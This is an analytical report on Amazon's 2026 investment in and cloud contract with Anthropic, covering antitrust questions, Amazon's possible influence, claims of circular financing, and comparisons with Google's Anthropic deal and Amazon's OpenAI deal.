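No competition authority appears to have announced a review of the April agreement. PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* (2026) described growing concern among regulators in June that cloud companies and AI developers were using alliances to lock up computing, data and distribution. But the competition cases made public involve other companies. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes US inquiries into the chip designer Arm and into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FTC inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI that became public in September 2026 is about possible harm to consumers, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

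Amazon's investment may have escaped review partly because the stock is nonvoting. US law requires companies to notify the authorities before many large purchases of voting stock, but generally not before purchases of nonvoting stock. Amazon could therefore invest billions of dollars without triggering an automatic review. The authorities can still challenge such a purchase if they think it will substantially reduce competition.

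Competition law also gives Amazon a reason to avoid a board seat. US law generally forbids one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and Amazon sells its own Nova models, which compete with Claude. Lichtenberg compares Amazon's position to Microsoft's in 1997, when Microsoft helped rescue its rival Apple by buying nonvoting stock.

### Can Amazon influence Anthropic without votes?

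Amazon may have informal influence over Anthropic because it supplies Anthropic's computing capacity, has promised it money, sells its models and owns a large stake in it. A disagreement in one of these relationships could affect the others. For example, if Anthropic resisted a higher fee on sales through Bedrock, Amazon could become less helpful about the timing of new capacity, which would also delay money from the facility. Amazon would not have to threaten this, because Anthropic's managers would know the risk.

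According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic says in its final prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are difficult to anticipate or mitigate. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

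Computing capacity is probably Amazon's most important source of influence. The prospectus warns that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, including Anthropic's competitors "in which they have invested". Amazon has invested in one of those competitors, OpenAI. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, worries more generally that a dominant cloud company could favor its own AI products through prices, access to computing or technical integration.

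Anthropic also relies on the three companies for sales. Their cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, Lichtenberg reports. The companies keep a fee on each sale and, according to the prospectus, can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Amazon could use that knowledge when it sets prices for Nova or negotiates its next contract with Anthropic.

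#### Anthropic's alternatives

Anthropic has spread its business widely enough to limit what any one partner can demand. Sean calculated that it has promised at least $276.2 billion to the three big cloud companies. About 40% of that goes to Amazon, and a larger share goes to Google. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, which makes Amazon's share about 12%. The other suppliers include Broadcom, SpaceX, Nscale and Akamai.

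The size of the Google contract is good evidence that Amazon doesn't have strong influence over Anthropic. If Amazon could direct Anthropic's affairs, it probably wouldn't have let Anthropic give more business to a competitor. It would also have had reason to stop Anthropic from selling Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Amazon either couldn't prevent these deals or didn't think preventing them was worthwhile.

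Amazon has little power as a lender. About $15 billion remains under its facility, while Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Anthropic owes only about $5 billion, before interest, on the notes that Amazon still holds, and could easily repay it if Amazon demanded the money early.

Other suppliers are less helpful in a sudden shortage, because a new contract doesn't provide working chips immediately and Anthropic already depends heavily on Amazon's Trainium. If Amazon delayed several hundred megawatts of capacity for six months, Anthropic might have to limit customers' use of Claude or postpone training a model, even if it had a contract with Google for delivery in 2028.

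But such a delay would also hurt Amazon, which would lose revenue from data centers and chips built with Anthropic's orders in mind. Amazon's investment gives it another reason for restraint. At early December's share price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's stock would cost Amazon about $42 billion on paper, almost four times the average annual payment Anthropic has promised AWS. Amazon could credibly press for somewhat better terms, but a threat to cripple Anthropic would not be very believable.

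#### The June 2026 export order

One episode put Amazon and Anthropic on opposite sides. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide. Anthropic said the government believed people could bypass a safeguard meant to stop them from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities.

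Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who had raised security concerns about the models with senior officials that week, according to a single unnamed source in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) presents Jassy as the cause in its headline, but the Reuters report supports only the claim that he was one of the people who complained before the order.

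If the report is accurate, Amazon's stake did not stop Jassy from raising concerns that could harm Anthropic's business. He could have raised them even if Amazon owned no shares, since any large technology company can take its worries to the government, and Amazon had its own reasons to care about software attacks. The episode suggests that Amazon had no private right to veto the models, although it may have raised the matter with Anthropic first.

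There is no public evidence that Amazon has used its contracts or its stake to change a decision by Anthropic. Zinner says of the suppliers in general that their contracts give them rights their shares don't, but that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them as pressure. Private pressure would be hard for outsiders to detect, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

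Amazon can probably influence commercial terms, such as what Anthropic pays, which chips it uses and how soon its computing capacity arrives. There is much less reason to think Amazon can influence Anthropic's leadership, research or safety policies, because it can't remove the people who decide them and would lose heavily by damaging the company. Amazon's influence would grow if computing became scarcer or if Anthropic ran short of money and needed the facility.

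## What did Anthropic promise in return, and is the money circular?

Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it needs the capacity. Critics call deals like this circular because the supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue. Some of Amazon's money probably comes back this way. But Amazon's new investment is at most 23% of the promised spending, and sales to customers covered about 96% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon faces a larger risk from a slowdown at Anthropic, which would hurt it as both a supplier and an investor.

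### What does the money buy?

The "more than $100 billion" announced in April and the $110 billion in the prospectus refer to the same ten-year commitment. In its April statement, Anthropic said the money would go to "AWS technologies", including Graviton processors and Trainium2 through Trainium4 chips. Anthropic also has an option to buy later generations of Amazon's chips. In return, Amazon will deliver up to 5 gigawatts of capacity over several years.

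Anthropic will probably pay much more than the $110 billion minimum. If it used all 5 gigawatts for ten years, the minimum would come to only $22 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of AI capacity generally costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, so Amazon would struggle to make a profit at that price. The minimum therefore probably covers only part of the capacity, or reflects an expectation that much of it will arrive late in the decade.

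The bank Wells Fargo also expected far more than the minimum, forecasting that Anthropic would bring AWS $115 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2028 alone, according to *Wall Street view*, a summary of analysts' notes on the deal. This ambitious forecast averages about $38 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was paying all its computing suppliers combined in the third quarter of 2026.

### What happens if either side falls short?

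Sean reports that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Amazon the difference. For example, if it had spent $90 billion by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion. Neither company has said whether there are also yearly minimums, which would make Anthropic pay for a shortfall much sooner.

Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to do what it promised, and doesn't fix it. Anthropic has a clearer right to cancel under its contract with Microsoft, which lets it cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Sean lists no such right against Amazon.

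It is also unclear whether the minimum falls if Amazon supplies too little capacity. If Amazon supplied only enough for Anthropic to spend $70 billion, charging Anthropic the other $40 billion would make it pay for Amazon's failure. The contract therefore probably excuses a shortfall that Amazon caused, but neither company has published that part.

#### The performance of Amazon's chips

The cloud contract includes obligations on chip performance, which probably fall on Amazon. In its first-quarter 10-Q, Amazon did not disclose any performance targets or what happens if the chips miss them.

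Such obligations matter because Anthropic has promised to buy chips that it can't yet test at scale. AWS customers won't receive Trainium4 until 2027, and the contract runs for nine years after that. If a chip did 20% less work than Amazon had promised at the same price, $11 billion would buy only as much computing as Amazon had promised for $8.8 billion. Anthropic would have to buy more chips to serve the same customers.

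A contract of this kind might make up for weak performance by having the supplier provide extra chips, lower the price or give credit toward future bills. A severe and lasting failure might also count as a material breach and let Anthropic leave. Any of these terms would give Anthropic some protection, but its public filings don't show which it has.

### Does the spending depend on the investment?

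The companies agreed to the investment and the spending together, but nothing they have disclosed makes Anthropic's obligation to spend depend on Amazon's investment. The only known legal link is in the other direction, because Amazon's deliveries of capacity make the facility available.

The disclosed terms lead to different results depending on what goes wrong:

- If Anthropic never draws on the facility, it still owes AWS at least $110 billion.
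- If Anthropic spends too little, it must pay the difference, but no reported clause would undo Amazon's purchases of stock.
- If Amazon refused to fund a valid draw, Anthropic could presumably sue. It might also be able to leave the cloud contract if the two agreements have linked default clauses, but neither company has disclosed any.

Press accounts suggested a closer connection. The Next Web reported that Amazon got the cloud commitment "in return" for its investment. That is a fair description, since Amazon would hardly have bought stock at less than half the price others were offering without getting something else. The full headline of *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* adds that Anthropic "will use it to buy Amazon chips". Anthropic may well do so, but Amazon has disclosed no term requiring it.

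### How could the money be circular?

Suppose a cloud company invests $100 in a startup, and the startup spends all of it renting the cloud company's computers, which cost $60 to run. The cloud company now has its $100 back and owns shares in the startup. It reports $100 of sales and $40 of profit, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the startup's share price then rises, the cloud company can also report a gain on its stake.

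Fortune (2025) described the same movement of money in December 2025, when it reported on a possible $10 billion Amazon investment in OpenAI. ProMarket divides the cycle into four steps: "invest, spend, book, justify". In the last two, the investor books the startup's spending as revenue, and the resulting growth supports the share price that justifies the next investment.

ProMarket also notes that much of cloud companies' investment in AI startups has taken the form of credits for their own services. Credits automatically make the investment circular, because the startup can't spend them anywhere else. Anthropic mentioned no credits in its April statement, and the facility provides cash.

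The economist Dean Baker applied the charge to this deal in November 2026, after a fall in AI shares. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026), he argues that a "substantial portion" of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing comes, directly or indirectly, from those two companies. He counts both the cash they invested and money from other investors, who were more willing to back Anthropic because two such large companies had. Baker doesn't object to investing in a promising startup that is also a customer, but he worries that investors may misjudge how much of the demand comes from outside.

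Baker gets two details of Amazon's investment wrong. He counts $5 billion of stock purchases in 2026, when Amazon had made $10 billion, which understates the direct flow of money. He also overstates it by writing that Amazon has committed to buying more stock after the listing, when it has to do so only if Anthropic draws on the facility.

### How much of the spending could Amazon's money cover?

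The direct part of the charge is easy to test.

| Amazon's money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion paid in 2026 | $110 billion minimum spending | 9% |
| Up to $25 billion of new money | $110 billion minimum spending | 23% |
| $18 billion paid since 2023 | $141 billion Anthropic raised before its listing | 13% |

If Anthropic draws everything left in the facility and spends all of Amazon's new money on AWS, as in the second row, it would still need at least $85 billion from other sources. The third row uses the total Mowshowitz calculated in October. The listing and accompanying private sale raised more than $100 billion in further funding, which reduced Amazon's share to about 7%.

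The timing makes the money look more circular. Amazon paid the $10 billion in April and May 2026, just as the spending commitment began. That is about 11 months of payments at the average rate of $11 billion a year, so Amazon could have supplied most of the cash for the first year. But nobody can trace which dollars paid which bill, and Anthropic raised $60 billion from other investors in the May round alone.

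#### The charge was stronger in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic spent $1.35 billion on AWS in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, about $4 billion in total, according to ProMarket. By the end of September 2025, Amazon had invested $6.6 billion in Anthropic, more than enough to cover that spending.

Anthropic's revenue was also much smaller then. It took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while its AWS bill that year averaged almost $0.9 billion a quarter. Without investors' money, it would have had little left for salaries or other suppliers. Baker's indirect argument also fits this period better. Amazon's early support probably reassured other investors, but by November 2026 buyers of the stock could study Anthropic's accounts.

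#### How much does Anthropic add to Amazon's sales?

Anthropic's payments could make AWS appear to grow faster than outside demand would justify. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the payments, which average $11 billion a year, equal only about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, but they are a larger share of AWS's revenue.

AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $13 billion higher than a year earlier. If Anthropic paid the contract's average rate of $2.75 billion a quarter, it contributed roughly $1.9 billion of that increase. Without that contribution, AWS would have grown by about 34% instead of 39%. If AWS received half of everything Anthropic spent on computing that quarter, Anthropic's contribution would be about $4 billion, or nearly a third of the increase. Neither company has published the payment, but on either assumption, other customers account for most of AWS's growth.

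### Do Anthropic's customers pay for the computing?

Anthropic's revenue now covers most of its costs, which is the best reply to the charge that the money is circular. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results below from the amended prospectus. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
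|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| Total | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion loss |

Revenue was therefore about 96% of operating costs over the nine months, and Anthropic could have covered the $1.3 billion gap many times over without Amazon's money. The operating result leaves out the much larger paper losses on Anthropic's convertible notes.

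The third-quarter loss would be smaller without the $2.0 billion of non-cash charges it includes for a program that matches donations. The adjusted operating profit that Mowshowitz cites for the same quarter probably excludes these charges.

The average AWS payment is also modest compared with Anthropic's revenue. It equals 34% of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, and 16% at the pace of the third quarter. But if Wells Fargo's forecast is right, the payments would average more than half of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and Anthropic would have to keep growing quickly to afford them.

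AWS is also only one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic told investors that it earns more than $2 of revenue for every $1 it spends on computing infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Sean's figures imply about $2.07 for the second quarter but only $1.72 for the third, when the computing bill grew by 77% and revenue by 47%. Customers still paid much more in the third quarter than the computing cost.

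Some of the customers' money may itself be circular. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among Anthropic's customers, and some startups pay for Claude with money from investors. The public summaries don't show how much revenue this involves. Anthropic's sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces don't measure it, because most of that money presumably came from ordinary businesses.

#### Is the spending genuine?

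Circular deals are most misleading when the customer has no real use for what it buys. AccountingTools' *Circular Sales (#395)* considers whether Anthropic needs the services, whether it pays a normal price and whether it must buy a fixed amount.

Anthropic needs the computing capacity. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It would have no reason to pay high prices for extra capacity if it were renting Amazon's computers only to return Amazon's money.

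The price Anthropic pays AWS is harder to judge because neither company has published it. In a typical circular deal, the supplier overpays for the customer's stock and the customer overpays for the supplier's product. But Amazon seems to have underpaid for Anthropic's stock in April. If AWS made up for that by charging Anthropic less than usual for cloud services, the contract would understate AWS's revenue instead of inflating it.

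Anthropic must also buy a fixed amount, or pay as if it had. AccountingTools treats such an obligation as a reason for closer study, not proof of a circular sale. But the obligation would make high future spending weaker evidence of demand, since Anthropic would have to pay even if it no longer needed the capacity.

Baker is right that Amazon helped finance one of its own customers. His description fits 2024 and 2025 well but fits 2026 poorly, because Anthropic's revenue and its money from other investors are now much larger than anything Amazon has provided.

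### What if Anthropic's growth stalls?

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave AWS. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or stop with little or no notice. In June, customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than Anthropic's average annual payment to AWS.

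According to Sean, Anthropic must pay its suppliers a total of $69.8 billion in the year starting October 2026. That is slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, and it excludes salaries and other costs. Anthropic's cash, including what it raised in November, could cover one bad year, but several years without growth would be much harder.

Investors disagreed in autumn 2026 about how safe this made the suppliers. Sean described the cloud minimums as some of "the most bankable revenue" that the cloud companies have for building AI capacity, because Anthropic must make up any shortfall. Kahn stressed that the commitments could squeeze Anthropic badly if business conditions changed. Both points can be true, since the minimums protect the suppliers only if Anthropic can pay them.

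#### Amazon's losses would come together

Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Amazon could renegotiate or go to court, but it might not recover the full amount either way.

Amazon would still own the data centers, and could easily rent them to someone else if demand exceeded supply, as it did in 2026. But Anthropic would be most likely to stall when demand for AI was weak everywhere, or when a competitor using another company's chips was taking its customers. Amazon might then have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

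Amazon is also borrowing heavily while it builds data centers, and it must repay that debt whether or not Anthropic uses them. Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $119.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to its 10-Q.

The stake would lose value at the same time. In September, Amazon valued the stake on its books at more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend. Baker attributes roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 to its gains on Anthropic. He calculates that Amazon's stock traded at about 21 times its reported yearly earnings per share, but close to 40 times its earnings from operations. Investors who relied on the lower figure could be disappointed even if Anthropic merely stopped rising in value.

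Amazon might also have to put in more money, because a struggling Anthropic would be more likely to draw on the facility. That cash could then help Anthropic pay its AWS bills, and it would be more accurate to call the deal circular than it was in 2026.

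## How do the terms compare with Google's deal and with Amazon's deal with OpenAI?

In early 2026, Google also invested in Anthropic, and Amazon invested in OpenAI. Both deals, like Amazon's April deal with Anthropic, combined an early payment with a larger sum to follow. The three deals differ mainly in the conditions for the later money. Amazon's becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity, while Google's depends largely on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon must pay OpenAI the rest once OpenAI lists its shares or meets certain milestones. If data centers are late, Anthropic could therefore lose access to Amazon's later money, but Amazon would probably still be bound by its commitment to OpenAI.

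### Google's investment in Anthropic

Anthropic announced Google's investment on 24 April 2026, four days after Amazon's. Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google's condition was about Anthropic's performance, unlike the similar-sounding "commercial milestones" in Amazon's announcement.

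Google paid the same price as Amazon. Google's $10 billion investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the February funding, and Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026) gives the same valuation for Amazon's $5 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the S-1 that both companies bought Series G-2 nonvoting preferred stock. Amazon was therefore not alone in getting the low price it paid in April. Google had signed its agreement in March, when the February price was weeks old, and Amazon may have received the terms Google had already negotiated.

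According to the S-1, Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more through December 2030. Access depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties. Google can defer the money tied to revenue. Anthropic has not published the revenue targets but says it has exceeded them in the past. It had drawn none of the money by 30 June.

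A test based on twelve months of revenue is slow to reflect a slowdown. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion a quarter, the twelve-month total would still rise from about $50 billion at the end of 2026 to $68 billion by mid-2027. Anthropic could therefore stop growing and still pass a fixed target for some time, though it might soon miss a target that rose every year.

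#### Why $30 billion became $20 billion

The April announcement and Rijo's account of the contracts both put Google's conditional investment at $30 billion, while the S-1 gives $20 billion. Google probably invested the other $10 billion in the Series H round in May, because that round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, and Amazon supplied only $5 billion of that.

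Google's total spending supports this explanation. Lichtenberg reports that Google had invested about $23 billion before Anthropic's listing. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*, court documents from 2025 showed that Google had invested more than $3 billion and was due to invest another $750 million that September. The first purchase of 2026 would have raised the total to only about $14 billion, so Google must have invested roughly another $10 billion before the listing.

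| | Google's new money paid | Conditional money left |
|---|---|---|
| After the first purchase | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| After Series H in May (inferred) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| After the listing in November | $30 billion | $10 billion |

Google has disclosed little about its terms, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company" without naming Anthropic.

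### Did Google use its option in November?

Google used all or nearly all of its option. EconoTimes reported in October that the March agreement let Google buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock in a private sale at the listing price, and that any purchase would reduce the financing still available. Google bought about $10 billion of stock at $83 a share, and the private sale closed on 20 November, the same day as the public offering. Zinner reports that this cut the remaining financing from $20 billion to $10 billion.

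Anthropic therefore got the cash without meeting Google's conditions, but the purchase didn't increase the maximum Google might pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) noted before the sale that Google would be partly funding its existing obligations. The chip company AMD also bought $2.5 billion of stock that counted toward an earlier promise. So nearly half of the $26 billion private sale was money that suppliers had already offered with conditions.

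Amazon's $5 billion option worked in a similar way, but Amazon used it six months earlier, at a price about 29% lower.

AMD's contract also suggests how Amazon's option may affect what Anthropic can draw from Amazon's facility. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as it delivered chips and Anthropic put them to use. Its November purchase covers the first $2.5 billion that those milestones would release, so Anthropic can draw only the amount released beyond that. Amazon's facility becomes available in steps of $5 billion, according to Zinner. If Amazon's option works like AMD's purchase, it has used up the first step, and Anthropic can't draw anything until the second becomes available.

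#### The 14.99% cap

Google can own up to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon up to 12%, though either company can waive its cap. The 2025 court documents showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, was already barred from owning more than 15%, and had no votes, board seats or right to send an observer to board meetings.

Google has invested roughly $30 billion since then, but its share has slipped to 13.4% because Anthropic has issued so much stock to others. Google still has some room under its cap. If Anthropic drew the remaining $10 billion and issued shares at $83, Google would own about 14%. Amazon has already reached its cap. Zinner reports that amounts above either company's cap remain as interest-free notes.

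### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

Amazon reported in its first-quarter 10-Q that it had bought $15.0 billion of OpenAI's Series C preferred stock and had agreed to buy another $35.0 billion. The $50 billion total is twice the maximum it promised Anthropic in April.

Amazon may invest any part of the $35 billion early. It must invest the rest when OpenAI meets specified milestones or lists its shares in the United States, whichever happens first. This obligation is subject to conditions, but Amazon did not describe them or say what the milestones are. The obligation ends on 31 December 2028, or sooner in some circumstances.

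Amazon pays the fixed Series C price even if some conditions are met only after OpenAI goes public, in which case it receives publicly traded common stock. If that price were $100 a share, for example, Amazon would have to pay $35 billion whether the stock it received was worth $52.5 billion (at a market price of $150 a share) or $21 billion (at $60).

Before a listing or a milestone, the fixed price favors Amazon. Amazon can buy early if OpenAI's value rises and wait if it falls. If neither event has happened by the deadline, Amazon can let its commitment lapse. But once either event happens, OpenAI can require Amazon to buy at the fixed price, even if nobody else would pay it.

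Amazon consistently describes its Anthropic stock as "nonvoting" but doesn't use that word for its OpenAI stock. The OpenAI shares may therefore carry votes, although the 10-Q doesn't describe their voting rights.

### The terms side by side

The table covers all the later money in each deal, including what Amazon and Google have already invested through their options or in funding rounds.

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Amazon and OpenAI |
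|---|---|---|---|
| Early payment | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Later money | Up to $20 billion | Up to $30 billion | $35 billion |
| Who must perform | Amazon, by delivering capacity | Mainly Anthropic, by reaching revenue targets | OpenAI, by meeting milestones or listing |
| Who may refuse | Anthropic, which need not draw | Anthropic, which need not ask; Google can defer money tied to revenue | Amazon, but only until a milestone or listing |
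| Security for the later money | Stock up to the cap, otherwise notes | Stock up to the cap, otherwise notes | Series C preferred stock or listed common stock |
| Price | Series H price for the May purchase; unclear for draws | Listing price for the November purchase; unclear for draws | Series C price |
| Effect of a listing | Starts a 30-month countdown | Let Google buy $10 billion of stock | Obliges Amazon to buy the rest |
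| Expiry | About May 2029 | December 2030 | 31 December 2028 or earlier |

Zinner describes Anthropic as the party that meets Amazon's capacity milestones. The table instead follows Amazon's 10-Q, in which Amazon must reach them.

So far, meeting a condition does not appear to have triggered any later payment to Anthropic from Amazon or Google. The conditions now matter only for the remaining $15 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Google.

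#### How large are the investments compared with the cloud contracts?

In each deal, the AI company also agreed to buy computing from its investor. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. OpenAI had already agreed to spend $38 billion with AWS, and in early 2026 it added $100 billion over eight years.

| Deal | Most new money the investor might provide | Customer's spending commitment | Investment as a share of spending |
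|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | $25 billion | $110 billion | 23% |
| Google and Anthropic | $40 billion | $121.3 billion | 33% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |

By this measure, Amazon's deal with Anthropic is the least circular of the three. If the comparison for OpenAI includes only the $100 billion in spending added in 2026, Amazon's investment in OpenAI could cover half of it.

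Google's percentage may be too high, because Anthropic also plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on capacity that uses Google's TPU chips and would be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Google is one of the suppliers of that capacity, so it would directly receive only part of the money.

### What if the data centers are late?

Suppose that in each deal, the investor promised its customer new data centers by June 2028 but doesn't open them until June 2029. The customer was counting on both the computing capacity and the investor's money.

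Amazon misses the milestone, so Anthropic can't draw on that part of the facility. The facility expires in about May 2029, a month before the data centers open, and Anthropic permanently loses access to the money unless the contract extends the deadline. Amazon loses a year of cloud revenue because the data centers are late, but it also no longer has to provide the money.

**Google and Anthropic.** The delay could block Google's money only indirectly, by reducing Anthropic's revenue. Suppose Anthropic's revenue target for the year is $100 billion and the missing capacity would have earned it $10 billion. If Anthropic would otherwise have earned $120 billion, it still meets the target with $110 billion. But if it would have earned $105 billion, it falls to $95 billion and Google can defer the money, even though Google caused the shortfall. The contract might excuse such a shortfall, and Anthropic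 would also have until December 2030 to recover and ask again.

If the third-party computing agreements in Google's deal require a supplier to deliver capacity, a delay by that supplier could block Google's money even when Anthropic's revenue is high.

**Amazon and OpenAI.** If Amazon's data centers are late and OpenAI lists in October 2028, Amazon must still buy the remaining shares unless the undisclosed conditions excuse it. It would pay the full Series C price for stock that its own delay may have made less valuable. If OpenAI doesn't list and its milestones depend on the new capacity, the delay might push them past the December 2028 deadline, and Amazon would then owe nothing.

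The same delay therefore reduces Anthropic's financing under Amazon's terms and might do so under Google's. Under the OpenAI terms, a listing shifts much of the financial risk to Amazon. In all three cases, the customer still goes without the computing capacity for a year.

#### What if customers stop buying?

A fall in demand would have almost the opposite effect. Anthropic could still draw on whatever part of Amazon's facility was open. Google could defer its investment once the fall appeared in the twelve-month revenue figures. OpenAI would probably miss any sales milestone and might postpone its listing, which would let Amazon wait for the deadline to pass.

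Anthropic could therefore still get Google's money if construction at Amazon is slow, and Amazon's money if Anthropic's sales are weak. But it could lose access to both if late data centers leave it with too little capacity to meet its revenue targets.

The conditions also affect how quickly Amazon might need cash. The Anthropic facility becomes available in stages, but if OpenAI goes public, the whole $35 billion could come due at once, on a date Amazon doesn't choose. That is about a quarter of the $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities Amazon held at the end of March 2026.
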